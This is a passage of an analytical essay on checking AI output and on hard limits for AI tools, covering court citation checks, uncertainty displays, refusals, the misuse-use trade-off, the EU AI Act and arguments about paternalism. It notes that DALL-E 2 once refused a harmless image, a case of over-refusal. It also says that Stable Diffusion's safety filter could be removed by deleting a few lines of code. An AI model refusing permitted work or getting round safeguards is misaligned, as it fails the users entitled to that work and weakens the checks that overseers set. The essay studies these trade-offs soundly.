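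Even with links to sources, the user still has to do most of the reading and decide whether the source supports each claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and NotebookLM link statements to source files without indicating which statements are most likely to be wrong. If the source is a 200-page report, a link to its first page only saves the user from searching for the report, whereas a link to the exact paragraph could save hours of reading.

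A tool could also require users to check sources, for example by having them mark the passage that supports each claim before they export the text. The Texas lawyer who makes his staff print every case and mark the relevant passage uses a paper version of this check. It is harder to fake than a tick box, because finding a convincing passage is most of the work of checking. Opening each source at the right page would make the check quicker. But a user in a hurry could still mark any passage that looks roughly relevant, and none of these experiments tested such a requirement.

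Highlights can speed up checking without making it more accurate. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged a language model's answers to maths and reading questions. Colour highlights connected facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. Students took about 47 seconds per answer with the highlights and 62 without them, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was correct, which could lead users to miss more errors.

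Another approach is to highlight where the model's output is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw only the answers. Everyone could open the model's links or search the web.

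None of the three displays made people more accurate. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant who saw no need to verify said that the AI had summarised "all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. A display that marked incorrect claims more reliably might improve accuracy.

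### Which users each design helps

A pause is most useful to someone who would recognise the error on a second look. An accountant who reads a summary too quickly may notice on rereading it that the profit is larger than the revenue, but someone with no training in accounting could look at the same figures for an hour without seeing the problem. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. When participants didn't verify, it mostly seemed to be because they lacked the knowledge.

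The mistaken user may have the same difficulty. An invented court case looks like a real one, so 30 seconds of thought won't necessarily make her suspicious. A broken link might, since some participants in the medical experiment realised from the AI's broken links that it had made a mistake.

A pause before accepting an AI's draft may not help users who underestimate the risk, because they may just decide again that the draft looks fine. Giving their own answer first might help them more, because a disagreement with the AI would show that at least one of the answers was wrong. They could still misjudge which one, and the method works only for tasks they can do themselves. Few people would use it for a long task such as writing a report.

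The informed user gains most from easier checking, because she already knows why she might want to check. She may respond to friction by giving up the tool. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), people described using AI less, even for tasks it could do, because of the work of dealing with its failures. Giving up the tool prevents its errors, but the user also loses any time a well-checked draft would have saved.

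If checking becomes quick enough, the differences between these users matter much less. Suppose software could check every reference in a draft using $10 worth of the user's time. Each of the three expects to lose more than that by skipping the check, so they would all run it if they thought it found most errors. The software would catch invented references, but not real ones that the draft misdescribes.

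## Hard limits and when they are justified

A court could run reference-checking software itself and refuse any brief that cites a case the software can't find, whether the lawyer trusted her chatbot or was short of time. Education, friction and penalties are meant to change what the user decides, whereas a hard limit takes that decision away. It therefore works on the mistaken user, the optimist and the informed user alike.

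Research on drink-driving provides good evidence that hard limits work on people who know the risk. An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition, and the car won't start if the driver has been drinking. Courts mostly order interlocks for people with a conviction, who almost certainly know the law. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) found that re-arrest rates were typically about two thirds lower among drivers with an interlock than among comparable drivers without one. After the interlocks were removed, the two groups had similar rates again. The interlocks had stopped these drivers without changing their willingness to drive drunk, much as lockouts stopped one Tesla driver only until his next trip.

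### Checks on court filings

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested software that could check citations for courts. They planted citation errors in passages from real US appeal briefs, most filed before chatbots were common, and had GPT-5 look for the errors using legal databases and the web.

| Planted error | Share caught |
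|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation does not match the original | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Automatic checks of page numbers worked poorly because free databases often omit them. Invented cases are the safest errors to reject automatically, since a case either exists or doesn't, but the two sides in court often dispute whether a real case supports a claim.

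How often the software mistakes a real case for an invented one matters just as much for automatic rejection, but the researchers' summary gives no figure for this. Such mistakes could be fairly common, because many court opinions are available only in paid databases and some are missing even from those. Liu and colleagues propose a milder system, in which software flags likely problems at or before filing and court staff help people fix them.

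In the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite and that the filing system reject outright any brief with a copy missing. He argues that an invented case could never pass, because it has no text to attach. But in the Avianca case, the lawyers filed copies of opinions that ChatGPT had made up. To catch such fakes, the system would have to compare each copy with an official source, and it could then look up the case without needing the copy.

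Another proposal in the National Law Review would require lawyers to link each citation to a reputable database, so that a lawyer would discover a fake when she tried to link to it. That works if she adds the links herself, but if a chatbot adds them, somebody still has to open each one to check it. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports that one legal ethics specialist doubts the rule would stop fake cases and worries about the burden on overworked lawyers.

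The US federal appeals court in Denver instead requires everyone who files there to certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can strike a filing that breaks the rule, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine. The rule isn't a hard limit, because a lawyer can sign without checking. Walter argues that such certificates add nothing in practice, since lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them. The certificates may do more for people representing themselves, some of whom will learn from the form that they were supposed to check.

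Academic conferences could use automatic checks too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the number of papers with invented references at the main computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Most of these papers contained only a few, which makes them hard to find by hand. People who publish at these conferences study language technology, so most of them must have known that language models make things up. A submission system that looked up every reference would probably help them more than another lesson on hallucination.

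### Limits inside AI tools

A refusal stops a user from getting an answer that would probably be wrong or that she might use dangerously. Liu and colleagues suggest that models decline legal questions they aren't good enough to answer, or pass them to a stronger model. Passing the question on is better for the user because she still gets an answer.

Deciding what to refuse is harder when the danger depends on the user's plans. A chatbot that refused to discuss bromide might have protected the man who ate it for three months, but it would have been useless to someone asking about cleaning products. Asking the man why he wanted to replace chloride might have been enough to protect him. A higher refusal rate does not show that fewer people come to harm, since some people who are refused will get the answer elsewhere.

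Makers can also remove a function in particular circumstances. For example, browsers let people click through many security warnings, but a website's owner can require browsers to use only secure connections. If that site's security certificate fails, the browser offers no button to continue. The limit affects only sites whose owners asked for it, so it blocks little legitimate browsing.

Software that stops people from pasting confidential data into a public chatbot protects against both the employee who doesn't realise a file is sensitive and the one who doesn't care. But it can miss a client's secret that someone has paraphrased, and it can't stop an employee from typing the same facts into her own phone. The surveys of unapproved AI use described earlier covered company rules, not blocks like this, so they don't show how much the blocks help.

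Age limits are less precise because they don't depend on whether a user understands the risk. In late 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. The limit applies equally to a teenager who believes a character cares about him and to one who knows it is software but stays up all night talking to it. A fall in the number of teenagers using the service wouldn't show that they were safer. Some may have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, and others may have lost something that comforted them. Researchers would have to follow the teenagers themselves, not just their accounts, to measure the limit's effect.

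Restricted permissions for AI agents have the most predictable effect. If a coding agent has permission to read a database but not to delete anything in it, the agent can't wipe the database even if its user approves every prompt without reading it. Automatic review is less certain, though in Anthropic's test it stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. For a restriction to be a hard limit rather than friction, the user's employer has to control the setting so that the user can't switch it off.

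### Blocked legitimate use

All these limits also stop some people who were doing nothing wrong. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use trade-off. They mention that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 once refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They define misuse as intentional harm, but their method works whatever the user's motive. It multiplies two ratios:

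**value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)**

**targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)**

Their text inverts the targetedness ratio at one point, but this version matches their equation. The product is the harm a limit prevents divided by the value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the limit does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

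Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs, of which 20 cite an invented case and do $5,000 of harm each. The other 980 are sound and worth $10,000 each to the people who file them. The value ratio is about 0.01. Software that checks the briefs catches all 20 bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones.

A wrongful rejection that a lawyer can correct the next day costs her perhaps $200, or 2% of what the brief is worth. The targetedness ratio is then 50 × 50, or 2,500, and the product is about 26. But if the rejection makes her miss a deadline and lose everything the brief was worth, the targetedness ratio falls to 50 and the product to about 0.5, so the software does about twice as much harm as good with the same error rate. A court that wants to reject filings automatically should therefore give people a few days to fix them and have someone who can overrule the software.

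Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting what an AI tool can do is most defensible when other measures aren't enough, the possible harm is large and the restriction is well targeted. They also point out that measures which act later, closer to the harm, are usually better targeted because more is known by then. For example, it is hard to tell from a request for a court case whether a chatbot's user is writing a brief or a crime novel, but a check in the court's filing system would apply only to documents submitted to the court.

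### Moving to other tools

A limit on one tool may lead people to switch to another. Some limits are also easy to remove. According to Anderljung and Hazell, users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

The research on unapproved AI described earlier suggests that this happens at work, where some staff turned to public chatbots because the approved tools couldn't do what they needed. But it doesn't show how many people obey a ban.

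A limit can reduce harm even if many people get around it. Suppose 100 employees would upload client files to a public chatbot from their work computers. If the company blocks the chatbot, 70 of them give up and 30 use their own phones. The block reduces the number of leaks unless an upload from a phone is more than 3.3 times as likely to cause one. Phone uploads might be that much riskier if employees have free accounts with weaker privacy terms and the company can no longer see what they upload. An approved tool that does the same job would give the 30 less reason to use their phones.

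Users switching tools to avoid a limit is a smaller problem when the limit applies at a step everyone has to go through. A lawyer can change chatbots in a minute, but she has to file her brief with the court hearing the case.

### Taking more risk when protected

People may also become less careful because a limit protects them. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for this effect, called risk compensation, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside the cars.

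Later evidence on seat belts is more reassuring. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared US states as their laws changed. It found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if drivers had become more reckless. People in cars may compensate for some protections and not others, so neither result necessarily applies to AI tools.

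The danger of a hard limit on an AI tool is that users stop looking for the errors it doesn't cover. Suppose a lawyer's AI drafts contain 100 errors over several years, of which 50 are invented cases and 50 are real cases misdescribed. She reads every case and catches 80% of each kind, so 20 errors get through. Then the court starts to reject invented cases automatically. If she keeps reading as before, only 10 errors get through. If she relies on the court's check and stops reading, all 50 misdescribed cases get through.

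A colleague who never read the cases would make 50 errors instead of 100. The limit helps people who weren't checking but may harm the clients of people who were. No experiment described here measured which effect is larger. A court could find out by checking a sample of briefs for misdescribed cases before and after it introduced the software.

### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against what remains, and warn people only about what they can neither remove nor guard against. The maker of a paper shredder might first make the slot too narrow for a finger, then add a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and finally print a warning about loose ties. The warning comes last because it works only if people understand it and are willing to follow it. The narrow slot protects even a child who can't read the warning and an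 office worker who has read it but is in a hurry.

Developers of an AI research tool might first restrict it to citing documents it has retrieved, then block the export of any report whose references don't match those documents, and finally warn users that the tool may still misdescribe its sources. Many chatbot makers have relied heavily on warnings, perhaps because a disclaimer costs almost nothing and annoys few customers.

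The EU's AI Act applies the same order to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training. The European Commission's *Article 9* page has the current text.

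The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines foreseeable misuse to include use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The definition doesn't mention what the user knew. Misuse is foreseeable both from a recruiter who thinks the software never errs and from one who is too busy to read the applications, so a provider has to consider both.

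The Act separately defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use intended by the provider and specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This addresses a criticism in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition above doesn't explain whose intentions determine a system's purpose. A provider whose adverts show a recruiter hiring people without reading their applications would find it hard to argue later that this was misuse.

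However, the duties have gaps. One paragraph of Article 9 requires measures against the risks of intended use but doesn't mention misuse, while a later paragraph seems to cover both. *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the instructions should include the risks of foreseeable misuse, but that addressing such misuse shouldn't require special training from providers.

These duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems cover agents too, but a general chatbot that a lawyer uses for research isn't usually high-risk.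 The amended Act still requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell an AI system that can readily produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. Regulators judge the safeguards against foreseeable misuse, including easy ways of getting round them. The regulation lists refusal training and usage restrictions among the options. Many people who make such images mean harm, so the rule is only partly about the users discussed here. Still, it shows that lawmakers have required something close to a hard limit where they consider the harm severe.

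### Mill's bridge

Even a limit that works may wrong the person it stops. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote, someone may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really take away his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might collapse but isn't certain to, Mill thought people should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

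The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). What he called soft paternalism allows the state to stop someone from harming himself only if his choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because he doesn't know the facts, or temporarily, to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows the state to overrule a competent adult's voluntary choice for his own good.

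Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably make mistakes that defeat their own aims, and that giving them information often doesn't help. Someone who wants a long and healthy life but keeps smoking isn't getting what he wants, so she would ban cigarettes. She would allow coercion only if it serves the person's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to achieve its goal.

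These views can be tested on the three users from the earlier example, who each skip a $400 check on a tool that gets one draft in five wrong. For now, suppose an error would harm only the user.

**The mistaken user** expects to lose $50 by skipping the check but stands to lose $1,000. She is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Mill and Feinberg would allow someone to stop her long enough to tell her the true error rate, but would let her skip the check if she understood it and still wanted to. This supports a temporary limit, such as blocking export of the draft until she has seen the figures. Conly could support a permanent limit, but only if it worked better than telling her the error rate.

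**The optimist** is a harder case for soft paternalism. He knows the general error rate but wrongly thinks his own is one in 50. If this mistake makes his choice involuntary, almost any flattering belief about oneself might do the same, and soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism. If his choice is still voluntary, soft paternalism doesn't permit anyone to stop him from making a mistake that costs him $600 on average. One answer is to show him the errors in his old drafts before treating his choice as voluntary. Conly's argument fits him best, because he would be better off by his own standards if someone made him check.

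The informed user correctly expects to lose $300 by skipping the check. A limit would make her spend $400 to avoid that loss. Mill and Feinberg would not restrict her for her own good. On these numbers, neither should Conly, who makes the strongest of these arguments for paternalism, because the limit would leave the user $100 worse off by her own standards.

A limit usually has to apply to all these people, which is a practical problem for Conly. Suppose a company makes everyone check, and each mistaken or optimistic user gains $600 on average. Everyone else, like the earlier user writing a low-stakes note, loses $200. The limit does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of users are mistaken or optimistic. Even then, those who judged the risk correctly may reasonably resent losing money to protect those who didn't.

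### Harm to other people

The answer changes for the informed user once her errors harm others. In the full version of the example, a limit costs her $100 per draft and saves other people $600 on average. Mill's defence of liberty doesn't apply here, because he accepted that society may restrict people to prevent harm to others. She is more like a bus driver with sleeping passengers than like the man on the bridge. A driver who knows that the bridge is unsafe can accept the risk for himself, but not for his passengers.

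Some of the other people affected might agree to the risk. A client could accept unchecked work for a lower fee if the lawyer told him how often the tool was wrong. But the opposing side in a lawsuit hasn't agreed to it, and neither has a pedestrian hit by a distracted driver. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, note that people who can't opt out of an AI system's effects may be more likely to suffer harm from it, and to suffer it more often.

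Harm to others is a reason to restrict the choice of a user who knowingly accepts a risk, but not always with a hard limit. A fine equal to the harm would also make her check the AI's output, and she could still skip the check on a draft that could hurt nobody. But fines have little effect on users who misunderstand the risk, and no payment can undo a death. The case for a hard limit is therefore strongest where an error could do others serious or irreversible harm and the limit would block little useful work.

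A limit that was justified when it began can also become wasteful. If a better model makes only one error in 20 drafts, checking prevents an average of $75 in losses to the informed user and $150 in harm to others, but it still costs $400. Unless some errors are far more damaging than this, the limit now costs more than it saves. Whoever imposes it has to keep measuring the tool's error rate and the harm those errors cause, and remove the limit when it is no longer justified.
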